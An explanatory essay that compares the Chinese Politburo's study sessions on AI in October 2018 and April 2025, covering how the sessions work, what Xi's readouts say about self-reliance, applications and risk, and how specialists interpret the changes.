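# The Politburo study sessions on AI of October 2018 and April 2025

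## What is a Politburo study session, and what did Xi say at the 2018 session on AI?

The Politburo is the group of roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping. Several times a year, its members meet to study one subject. An expert usually lectures, the members discuss the lecture, and Xi gives a speech. The party calls these meetings 集体学习 ("collective study"), and English-language writers mostly call them study sessions. The Politburo has held two study sessions on artificial intelligence, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025.

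People who follow Chinese AI policy pay attention to these two sessions because Xi rarely speaks about AI at length. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, counted the 2025 remarks among "precious few utterances" on AI to come directly from him. But the record is incomplete, because the party has published neither the full speeches nor the lectures. The fullest public account of each session is an official summary, usually called a readout, from the state news agency Xinhua. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, pointed this out after the 2025 session.

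### How a session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the sessions soon after he became party leader in 2002. The first, on 26 December 2002, was about the constitution. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 sessions by the middle of 2021, or about eight a year, most of them held on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting. The pace has since been less regular. People Daily Online's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, shows nine sessions for 2023 and five for 2025, on subjects ranging from World Trade Organization rules to the management of religion.

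The members normally meet in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai, the Beijing compound that houses the party and government headquarters. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, describes an oval table with places in order of rank. The general secretary sits at one end and the lecturer faces him from the other. Ministers and other officials whose work relates to the subject can also attend. Hu's format allowed two hours: 80 minutes for the lecture, 30 for questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks.

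According to Lu's *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007), the party's Central Policy Research Office picks each session's topic and hands it to a ministry. The ministry assembles a team of researchers and selects a lecturer, whom the Central Committee's General Office has to approve. The team usually gets three months to write the lecture, and both offices check the final text. The lecturer then gives two or three full-dress rehearsals, at which officials comment on volume, tone and pace. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of world politics who lectured in 2004, recalled spending four months and several mock seminars on a 45-minute talk. Gore and Hart both presume that the general secretary has the final say on the topic, but this is less certain.

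Xi kept the basic format but cut the lecturers from two to one, used more officials and fewer scholars, and held some sessions with no lecturer. He also seems to talk for longer. Gore estimated that the published text of Xi's speech at his first session as leader, nearly 7,000 characters, would take 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud. Gore considers the sessions under Xi closer to a "political charade" than to real learning.

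That judgment may be too harsh, but the evidence against it dates from Hu's time. China Daily (2007), a state newspaper, quoted a lecturer surnamed Liu who called the discussion "very open" and said the leaders' debates could be vigorous. Lu mentions a session on the history of Chinese socialism that ran past three hours, with more than an hour of discussion. Xinhua gave the members' own discussion of AI in 2018 one line, saying that they listened carefully and discussed the relevant issues.

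The study sessions do more than provide expert advice, which Lu notes the leaders can get from a specialist whenever they like. According to Lu, the sessions also signal the leadership's current concerns to lower officials and set those officials an example of diligence. They publicise new programmes, bring the leaders to a common view, help to get decisions carried out and build the leaders' image. A few have marked anniversaries or brought a talented lecturer into government. Staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions do far more for implementation than for the quality of decisions. Lu adds that people outside the leadership use the sessions too, which is relevant to the ones on AI. Because the choice of topic looks like an endorsement, campaigners can cite it in support of their cause, as advocates of legal reform could with the sessions on law.

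### What a readout can show

Gore calls Xinhua's reports "sanitised press releases". They give the topic, the lecturer and a selection of the general secretary's remarks, but leave out the discussion. The party occasionally publishes a full speech later, when that is useful to it. For example, it published Xi's November 2015 remarks on Marxist political economy in August 2020.

For either AI session, "Xi said" means that Xinhua reported him as saying it, mostly in paraphrase. He may also have raised subjects that the readout leaves out. Most officials see only the readout, and they work from it. Hart found that senior officials in the ministries study Xi's session speeches on topics in their field, and that later policies refer back to them. In June 2021, for instance, the industry ministry and the internet regulator cited Xi's remarks at a 2019 session in their guidelines on blockchain,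 the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. A readout is therefore weak evidence of what Xi privately thinks, but somewhat better evidence of what the leadership wants its officials to do. Even these readouts were new in Hu's day. Saunders (2007) recalled in *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* that observers had previously depended on anonymously sourced stories in Hong Kong newspapers.

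Several offices spend three months clearing the text, so it is also unlikely to contain new ideas. ChinaTalk describes the sessions as "less inflection points than moments of crystallization", in which the leader settles and broadcasts a view that has been forming for some time. A possible exception is the July 2023 session on the governance of the military, which came before a purge that removed nine generals that December, though the timing does not prove that the session led to the purge.

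### The session of 31 October 2018

China's main decisions on AI were already more than a year old by the October 2018 session. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan). It made AI a national strategy and set goals up to 2030, when core AI industries were to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries more than 10 trillion. The session's lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on the committee that advised on carrying out the plan. He later co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The same Politburo also held study sessions on big data in December 2017, blockchain in October 2019 and quantum technology in October 2020.

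The session took place during China's trade dispute with the United States. The Politburo also met that day to discuss the economy and conceded that "downward pressure" was growing. The next day, Xi spoke with President Donald Trump by telephone about trade.

The session was the ninth of that Politburo, and its topic was the "current status and trends" of AI development. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the whole readout in English. Xi said that faster development of AI affects whether China can seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution. He said that AI has a "lead goose" effect, pulling other technologies along with it, and that it was already affecting the structure of international politics and economics. He also called it a "strategic handhold" with which China could gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology.

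Xi then turned to what China lacked. He wanted scientists to push into the "no man's land" beyond the frontier and make breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. He said officials should address the country's shortcomings and make sure that the core technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also cited two strengths, China's vast quantities of data and its huge market, and called for training more specialists.

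Xi then turned to the economy. According to the official account, growth was slowing because China was deliberately shifting from "high-speed" to "high-quality" growth, and AI was meant to make up for some of the slowdown. Xi called for the use of AI in every sector, from farming to services, and for infrastructure to support it.

Xi then listed education, health care, sports, housing, transport, domestic service and the care of disabled and elderly people as fields for AI in daily life. He next turned to what the party calls social governance: systems to help officials make decisions, better prediction of what the public needs, smart cities, and the "deep application of AI in the field of public security", meaning policing and public order.

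Xi turned to risk only near the end. He told officials to analyse AI's "potential risks" more closely and guard against them, to protect both the people's interests and "national security", and to keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also called for research on "legal, ethical, and social issues related to AI" and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to keep its development healthy. The readout's two sentences on risk and law take up about 75 words in translation, out of well over a thousand. The readout closes with an instruction to officials at all levels to study the technology.

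The phrase at the end of the risk sentence, 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), became the party's standard phrase for acceptable AI. Its first word can mean either "safe" or "secure", so English translations of it differ. The passage names two things to protect, the people's interests and national security, but doesn't name any specific danger.

### What "risk" meant to officials in 2018

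Gao's lecture would be the natural place to look for an answer, but it is not public. On 26 October 2018, five days before the Politburo met, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature. The date comes from CCAS's *China-Internal*, a bulletin from India, and the full text of the lecture is public as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

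Much of it is about how far China trailed the United States. Tan counted 1,325 high-quality American papers at the research frontier against 248 Chinese ones, and cited a ranking of AI chip companies with no Chinese firm in the top ten. As an example of the harm this could do, he gave the American ban that year on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that depended on American parts. He concluded that China needed "independent, controllable" core technologies.

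Tan's use of "controllable" suggests that the Politburo's formula could be read in two ways. In his passage on ZTE, the word means that no foreign government can cut off the supply. Elsewhere in the lecture, he asked for "secure, controllable, and reliable development" while arguing for regulation, and there the meaning is closer to keeping the technology within limits. Xi's sentence appears beside a call for laws and ethics, which favours the second meaning, but an official in 2018 could easily have heard both.

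Tan dealt briefly with the dangers of AI. He told the legislators that general AI was "still in its starting phase", and he listed the fear that robots would rule the world within 30 years among misconceptions that could harm the field. He also thought it was a mistake to expect general intelligence very soon. The problems he took seriously were privacy, bias, driverless cars in traffic law, ownership of what AI creates, and a possible investment bubble. He mentioned *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that year by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on digital, physical and political threats. He said Chinese law and risk management lagged behind, and asked for an "open, and transparent AI supervision system". Tan was a senior scientist addressing senior officials in the same week, and his priorities were in much the same order as Xi's, though this doesn't prove that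 Gao told the Politburo the same things.

A party scholar writing six years later gives the word a more political meaning. Yang (2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, a study in a leading Marxist journal of Xi's statements on AI, quotes the 2018 risk sentence and praises its foresight. Yang then describes dangers that include hostile forces manipulating algorithms, and recommendation systems that subtly instil "historical nihilism" (the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past), neoliberalism and populism. These are threats to the party's own security, which the 2018 wording does not exclude.

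### How observers read it

Few people outside China dwelt on the risk passage. Bishop (2018) wrote the same day in *Politburo signals more support for economy; Politburo study session on AI*, an issue of his newsletter Sinocism, that Xi meant to "seize the commanding heights of AI" and to make China self-reliant in what the party saw as the main technological battleground of the future. South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* discussed the speech in the context of the trade war and described it as showing a "continued ambition for technological dominance". The "control" in that headline refers to control over core technologies, not to safety. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, their bulletin for CCP Watch, also highlighted the lines on winning in global competition and holding the high ground in key technologies.

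This was a fair reading of the text's main emphasis, but it also partly reflected what was available in English. The China Daily report, Cao (2018), *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges*, covers growth, core technologies and talent but not risk, law or ethics. DigiChina remarked that official media often gave less detail in English than in Chinese. Its own translation, published on 5 November, put "healthy development" in the headline and displayed the sentence on law and ethics as a highlighted quotation.

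Writers in China kept quoting the text for years. Yang sorts Xi's thinking on AI under four headings (strategic opportunity, technology as an enabler, ethical norms, people's livelihoods) and supports each with quotations from the 2018 session. Gao Wen himself returned to the text in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, on 24 February 2025. He quoted the "leading goose" line as Xi's, then repeated the sentence about gaining the initiative in global competition as his own, without quotation marks. Two months later, the Politburo met to study AI again.

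## What did Xi say in April 2025, and how does the text differ from 2018?

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. It was the twentieth study session of the Politburo that took office in 2022, and its subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision specialist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, an issue of Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he and his former supervisor founded China's first AI research institute at the university in 1986.

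The Chinese startup DeepSeek had impressed the party's top leaders with the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025. ChinaTalk points out that three months of preparation starting in January would end in April, so DeepSeek may have prompted the session. By then, the United States and its allies had been restricting chip sales to China for more than two years. Washington had also drafted the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would limit countries' access to computing power for AI based on which of three tiers they were in. China and the United States were also in a tariff conflict. At a meeting on the economy earlier on the day of the study session, the Politburo acknowledged mounting "external shocks", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’*.

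### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

DigiChina's contributors had a translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Xinhua, the state news agency, also published its own English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Both differ from the Chinese text in a few places that affect the meaning.

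Xi's main message, given in the opening paragraph, was that China should use its whole-nation system, rely on itself, put applications first and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". Under the whole-nation system (新型举国体制), the state mobilises national resources for chosen technologies. The term has no standard English translation. CSET translates it as "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" and Xinhua as "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". The term was not coined for AI. Xi was already applying it to medical research in March 2020, according to a compilation of his remarks on science that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put online in 2023.

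After a line on the lecture, the readout says that, according to Xi, China's overall strength in AI had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap". In the Chinese text he then concedes that there are still "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, in the translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSET's translation omits this sentence and goes straight to "We must face disparities head-on", so an English reader cannot tell which disparities Xi means. The omission looks like a slip, because Xinhua kept the sentence in its English version for foreigners, as did Bishop in Sinocism.

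To address these weaknesses, Xi called for more basic research and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, the underlying programs that other software needs to run. He wanted China to combine them into a hardware and software system that is 自主可控. CSET translates this as "autonomously controllable", which is unclear in English. DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous" for the first half, and explains the term as freedom from troublesome foreign dependencies or interference. Xi had already named the same bottlenecks in May 2018, when he told China's two national academies that high-end chips and basic software and hardware were still holding the country back, and that others still controlled its access to core technologies. But the readout of the October AI session mentioned neither chips nor basic software.

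The next paragraph is about industry. In 2018 Xi had cited two Chinese strengths, data and market size. He now added a complete industrial system and a wide range of settings for using AI. He called for using AI to upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones, coordinating the building of computing infrastructure, and sharing data more openly. He also wanted companies to lead an innovation system that includes universities, research institutes and users. Geopolitechs calls this the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led innovation. That is probably too strong, because Xi had already called for an innovation system with companies as its "main body" (主体) in his report to the 2017 party congress. The 2025 word, 主导 ("leading"), is slightly stronger.

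Xi then listed the tools of government support: intellectual property rules, taxes and spending, government procurement, access to facilities, and finance for technology. CSET's translation has him asking officials to "do a good job of writing S&T financing documents", but the Chinese is an idiom, literally "write a good essay on", which here means to make good use of technology finance. On talent, he called for AI education at every stage of schooling and for the general public, and for better ways to support and evaluate researchers.

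The last two paragraphs cover risk and international cooperation. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He said AI could become an "international public good" (国际公共产品), a phrase whose meaning commentators dispute. He also said that China should help the countries of the Global South (broadly, the developing world) build their technical abilities, and that governments should soon agree on a global framework of rules and standards. CSET's version of that sentence omits the qualification that the framework should have broad consensus.

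### The two texts side by side

| | 2018, as translated by DigiChina | 2025, as translated by CSET | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated subject | "current status and trends of AI development" | "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI | Supervision is new |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | "persist in being self-reliant"; chips and basic software | More prominent and more specific |
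| Applications | AI in industry, daily life, government and policing | "be strongly oriented toward applications" | More prominent, but mostly about industry |
| Risk | "potential risks"; "national security"; "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, warning and response; "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Stronger description and new systems; same closing formula; national security gone |
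| Named technologies | "deep learning", "human-machine cooperation", "autonomous operation" | Chips, basic software, computing power | AI techniques gone |
| Rest of the world | "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" | "international public good"; help for the Global South | Paragraph on cooperation is new |

The table has "secure" in the 2018 text and "safety" in the 2025 text only because the translators chose different words. Both Chinese texts use the same formula, 安全、可靠、可控, so the difference is not evidence that the party moved from worrying about attacks to worrying about accidents.

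The meaning of "controllable" is a little clearer in 2025 than in 2018. An official reading the 2018 text could have taken it to mean control over the supply of technology, the sense in which Tan Tieniu had used it before the legislature that week. The 2025 readout uses a separate term, 自主可控, for the supply problem, three paragraphs before the passage on risk. "Safe, reliable and controllable" comes directly after the call for warning and emergency systems, so it most naturally means keeping the technology within limits.

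Xinhua put self-reliance and applications in its 2025 headline. Both were already in the 2018 text, but that year's headline called only for "healthy development". The 2025 text covers a narrower range of applications, mainly upgrading industry and using AI to speed up scientific research. It drops the 2018 list of uses in daily life, government and policing, and mentions education only as a way to train people. It also omits the 2018 closing instruction that officials should study the technology.

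The 2018 readout named deep learning and several other features of AI at the time. In 2025 Xi spoke only of the "rapid progress" of a new generation of AI. The 2025 Chinese text contains no term for large language models, generative AI or AGI, although DeepSeek's language models were prominent in the news at the time. The technologies it names are inputs that China was struggling to make or buy.

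The 2025 paragraph on risk is about as long as the 2018 passage, roughly 75 words in English, but it is more prominent. The 2018 passage came at the end of a long paragraph on public services, while the 2025 one stands alone in a shorter text of about 700 words. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote in DigiChina's forum that a whole paragraph on safety is unusual in such high-level documents, where the subject often gets a sentence or two.

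The Chinese text of 2025 contains neither the phrase "national security" (国家安全) nor the 2018 reference to the people's interests. But the leadership still treated AI as a security matter. Two months earlier, the party and the State Council had listed AI among the things to monitor in an emergency plan whose stated purposes include protecting national security.

### What Xi had already said in 2018

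Xinhua's summary of the 2018 speech appears to have left out much of what Xi said about risk. The compilation from the Chinese Academy of Sciences attributes two further passages to the speech. In the first, Xi calls AI a "double-edged sword" that could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade people's privacy and challenge international norms. He cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the rise of powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. In the second, he says that China's research on AI safety is relatively weak and that its policies and laws lag behind. He asks for a system to supervise and assess AI safety, for research on what AI means for national security and state secrets, and for a "monitoring and early-warning mechanism" (安全监测预警机制).

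The extra passages come from a single source, which gives the date and occasion of the speech but not where the passages first appeared. But its other excerpts from the speech match Xinhua's readout almost word for word, so the extra passages are probably genuine. If they are, Xi already had two of the three systems in the 2025 risk paragraph in mind in 2018, and only emergency response was new. He returned to the subject in January 2019, when he told senior officials to speed up work on a warning and monitoring system for the security of science and technology, and to press on with legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving cars and drones.

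ChinaTalk describes the 2025 wording on risk as much more specific than earlier policy statements. That is true of the two readouts, but the speeches themselves may have differed much less, since Xi apparently listed specific harms in 2018 and the 2025 readout names none. The leadership clearly changed how much of Xi's discussion of risk it shared with officials and the public.

Wagner and Zhou note that no Chinese leader had called AI risks "unprecedented" before Xi did in April 2025. He had used nearly the same phrase more broadly in April 2018, when he told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, that the new scientific and industrial revolution posed "unprecedented challenges" (前所未有的挑战). The 2025 term, 前所未遇, literally means "not encountered before", and Xinhua translates it as "not seen before". It describes the risks as new, but not necessarily enormous.

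The 2025 text includes a paragraph on international cooperation, which the 2018 readout did not mention, although Xi had raised the subject elsewhere that autumn. Six weeks before the 2018 session, he wrote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries needed to work together on AI in law, security, employment, ethics and governance (Xinhua, *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕*, 2018). In November 2018 he told Asia-Pacific business leaders that nobody should keep the results of innovation to themselves, and that mishandling the new technologies could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

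### Earlier documents with similar wording

Between the two sessions, official bodies developed much of the language Xi later used about risk. In September 2021 a state committee on AI governance issued ethics guidelines, which CSET translated as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The guidelines require that people can stop an AI system at any time and that AI stays "always under human control". They specify no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

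Article 8 of the guidelines calls for stronger analysis of the potential risks of AI's development, in nearly the same words as the 2018 readout. It adds systematic risk monitoring and an effective early-warning mechanism (风险预警机制). Article 17 directs suppliers of AI products to prepare emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help with any necessary intervention. Together, the two articles contain all three parts of the 2025 formula. Article 9 calls for an AI governance framework and standards "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识). The last sentence of the 2025 readout repeats that phrase almost exactly, adding "global".

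In July 2024, the Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee gave AI safety a higher political priority. Its decision called on the authorities to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation Wagner and Zhou use. The instruction was short, but the Central Committee ranks above the ministries. The 2025 readout's call to improve the system for supervising AI follows from that instruction.

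Xinhua published the last of these documents, a revised National Emergency Response Plan, on 25 February 2025, two months before the session. The plan replaced a version from 2005. It requires local governments and ministries to monitor a long list of hazards, from weather, earthquakes and forests to infectious disease and unusual financial movements. The final item is 人工智能安全, which can mean AI safety or AI security. It comes right after network data security, so "security" may be the better translation here.

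### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

In Chinese emergency management, these three terms name successive stages, and the February 2025 plan explains each. Monitoring (监测) means collecting and combining information to spot early signs of trouble. Officials then analyse the signs and propose warnings and countermeasures.

Governments from county level upwards issue formal public early warnings (预警) at one of four levels, from blue through yellow and orange to red. Each warning must give the type of danger, the area it might affect and what people should do. Officials spread it by text message and emergency broadcast, and in remote places by beating gongs and knocking on doors. They can then move people and supplies, close off areas, or suspend classes, work and production.

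Emergency response (应急响应) starts when the event has happened or officials judge that it is about to. It also has four levels, based on the nature and severity of the event. Under the plan, officials should raise the level decisively in extreme low-probability, high-risk cases.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI, because the readout uses the vocabulary without defining it and names no particular risk. Nor does it specify what officials should monitor or what would justify a warning. Xi's phrase would cover either the modest version that the 2021 guidelines suggest, in which each company watches its own products and fixes faults, or the larger one that the national plan suggests, in which the state looks for signs of a public emergency.

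On AI, the plan goes no further than monitoring. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, but does not list AI among its examples of each. Officials would presumably classify an AI incident by the damage it did, for example as an industrial accident or a data security breach. The plan also does not make any department responsible for AI incidents. The closest fit is the party's central internet regulator, which coordinates the response to emergencies involving networks, data and information.

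## How do commentators read the difference?

Specialists on Chinese technology policy began publishing their readings within days of the April 2025 session. The largest collection is DigiChina's forum, with seven entries by eight people. All of them relied on the readout alone, and they agree on much of it, including the push for Chinese-made chips and wider use of AI. They disagree mostly about how worried the leadership had become and what it was competing for. Smaller disputes concern the lecturer and the phrase "international public good".

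### Did concern about risk rise?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case that it did. In the forum he called the line on unprecedented risks Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date", and said the instructions that followed "signal imminent regulatory action". He also thought the speech lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). This network of Chinese research institutes debuted in Paris in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

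The description "most direct" fits the published readouts but may not fit everything Xi has said, because he apparently quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI in the unpublished part of his 2018 speech.

Singer was less optimistic two months later. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote only that regulatory action "may be forthcoming". They described the people worried about catastrophic risks as a minority in Chinese AI policy, and judged that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. The association did not appear to have its own staff or budget, and it did not test models. By the autumn, the three wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

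Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more cautious from the start. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's policy on AI safety. The bodies that write Chinese standards already had detailed workplans, so they doubted that the speech would speed up this work much. They also left open which risks Xi had in mind. Chinese regulation at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, but standards bodies and national security experts had begun to discuss threats to human existence. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered such threats too. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, was slightly more hopeful and suggested that new standards or regulations might come faster.

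Statements by other officials in the preceding months support "amplifies", because they show that Xi was repeating in April what his subordinates had been saying since the winter. AI Safety in China reported that Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 that unchecked competition over AI was dangerous. In March, China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. Ten days before the session, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on national security in the party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in his paragraph on technological change, and he used the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

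Helen Toner, director of strategy at CSET, was struck by how consistent the readout is "with past CCP messaging on AI". She noted that, besides language models and AGI, it also leaves out reasoning models, agents and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). She acknowledged that the text gives only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking, and that the leaders might not want to stress these subjects in public.

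The 2018 readout named the techniques of its day, so the conventions of such texts can't explain why the 2025 readout omits newer ones. That makes it more likely that someone chose to leave them out, as Toner suspects. But the omission is also a break with 2018, which doesn't fit well with her stress on continuity. It also doesn't show that Xi was uninterested in the newer techniques. Four days after the session, he visited a start-up accelerator in Shanghai where much of the work is on large models.

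If concern did rise, fear is only one possible reason. A longer history that Singer co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The 2018 session took place during a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, when leaders thought of AI as specific tools such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. By April 2025 DeepSeek had restored their confidence, but the economy was weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. On this account, stronger words about risk partly reflect a belief that China is now strong enough to regulate AI.

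Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly argues in a July 2026 DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. But she sees the "posture shift" in Xi's speeches that month, and writes that leaders had previously tended to leave safety to the end or mention it dutifully. That understates the attention to risk in the 2025 readout, which gave the subject its own paragraph.

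A more basic objection concerns what "safety" means. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2024) study found that when senior leaders used the party's formula, the context usually suggested national security and control over the technology rather than the safety of the systems themselves. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and propaganda, made a similar point in reply to Singer's hopes for a Chinese-American consensus on safeguards, arguing that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". AI Safety in China took the formula's use in Chen's essay as a hint that he worried about losing control of AI, but a minister of state security could just as well have meant control by the party. Even the warning and emergency systems that Xi asked for could be aimed at a wave of forbidden content.

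### What does the choice of lecturer show?

The readout has one sentence on Zheng Nanning's lecture, so commentators have looked for clues in his career. Toner described him as "an old-school machine learning researcher" and took his selection as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in language models or AGI. AI Safety in China added that he has rarely discussed large models in public.

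The anonymous author at ChinaTalk read Zheng's career differently, noting that he has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that people have used technology to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity". The author also cited the 2021 paper on AGI risks that Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, co-wrote, and concluded that Xi's chosen experts are more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneers who warn of catastrophe, than Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who plays down such warnings.

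These few remarks are weak evidence for that reading. Gao's paper came out three years after his lecture, so it cannot be why the party picked him. "Double-edged sword" is a stock phrase that Xi apparently used in 2018, and Zheng's line about disasters refers to technology in general. Since at least 2016, Zheng has also listed giving machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour as the last of three great challenges for AI research. Someone who thought like Hinton would probably not set that as a goal.

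Toner's inference has a different weakness, because the leaders had other ways to learn about language models. According to Singer and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after his company's January release. Xi had also written a public letter of praise in 2024 to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who told a Shanghai conference that year that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Party offices also vet the lecture for months, so the lecturer's own research interests probably matter less than they would in a university seminar.

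ChinaTalk's profile contains a better explanation of why Zheng lectured. He works on robotics and industrial automation, and in 2023 he gave a talk on embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. In March 2025 the government named embodied intelligence as one of four priority industries of the future. Zheng has also argued since 2016 for pursuing basic research and applications together, or "grabbing with both hands". That is close to what Xi asked for, and it makes Zheng a natural lecturer for a session with applications in its headline.

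### Is China racing, and for what?

Newspapers described both sessions as part of a contest with the United States. In 2018 the South China Morning Post wrote of technological dominance, and in 2025 a news report in Business Recorder described China as vying with America "for supremacy". Among the specialists, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute came closest to this view, ending his entry with "game on for AI supremacy". He read the passage on chips and basic software as a direct response to an existential threat. In his account, Chinese leaders increasingly believed that Washington meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China, and they also expected the AI Diffusion Framework to cut China off from AI development elsewhere.

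Bill Bishop makes a more limited claim in Sinocism. He thought the United States and China had passed "the point of no return in building bifurcated AI systems", each with its own chips and software, and that relaxing US export controls would not change this. On this view, the session was bad news for the American chip company Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also reads the passage as a call for independence from foreign suppliers.

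The 2025 readout supports Bishop's reading more than Triolo's, since a government can want its own chips without trying to beat anyone to AGI. The 2018 readout referred openly to "global science and technology competition", but the Chinese word for competition (竞争) does not appear in the 2025 text, although Xi did speak of winning an advantage in AI. The Jamestown Foundation places the AI session within a strategy of "struggle" (斗争) against the United States, but that word comes from the Politburo's meeting on the economy earlier the same day, and the AI readout does not use it.

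*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the effects of arms-race rhetoric on AI policy, makes a stronger claim, citing the session as a case of party leaders presenting AI as a "zero-sum contest for national survival" and then removing restraints that might slow its deployment. The claim about removing restraints is hard to reconcile with the readout, in which Xi asks for laws and ethical rules to come faster.

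MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, describes the emphasis on AI sovereignty as relatively recent and says that earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. The readouts of the two sessions show nearly the reverse. Both call for self-reliance, and only the 2025 readout mentions international cooperation. MERICS may be right about other documents.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, doubts that China's main goal is AGI. She argues that China thinks its competition with the United States "can be won via AI adoption". She connects this to the "four orientations", a set of principles from 2020 in which Xi called for science to serve the economy. She also points out that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on access to computing power and data and did not put key resources behind chosen AGI champions. Loke expects the state to play a "pivotal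 but measured role".

Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) predicted a less measured response. The consultancy noted that AI was the only science and technology subject the Politburo had studied twice, and expected a wave of central and local support. It also expected local officials, afraid of missing out, to waste money by backing local companies "with scant regard to their long-term prospects". This prediction and the more measured one are both compatible with a strategy of adoption, but Trivium's is a reminder that Beijing does not control how each province carries it out.

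*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case against Loke and Toner. Johnson compares the two sessions directly and sees a "seven-year evolution" that ended in a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. He bases this partly on vocabulary. The 2017 AI plan included mathematical models and theory for general AI in its definition of "new-generation" AI, and Xi used the term "new-generation AI" in 2025, so Johnson infers that Xi was also talking about general AI. Johnson adds that Xi gave frontier research and adoption equal weight, and that the two support each other: adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while research opens the way to an AGI under Chinese control.

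He is right that the 2025 readout doesn't present research and adoption as a choice. Xi's paragraph on breakthroughs in basic theory comes before the one on industry. But the rest of the argument is weak. The 2018 readout also used "new-generation AI", so the term cannot show a change between the sessions. The language about the frontier was also bolder in 2018, when Xi urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" and seek "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs". Neither phrase appears in the 2025 readout.

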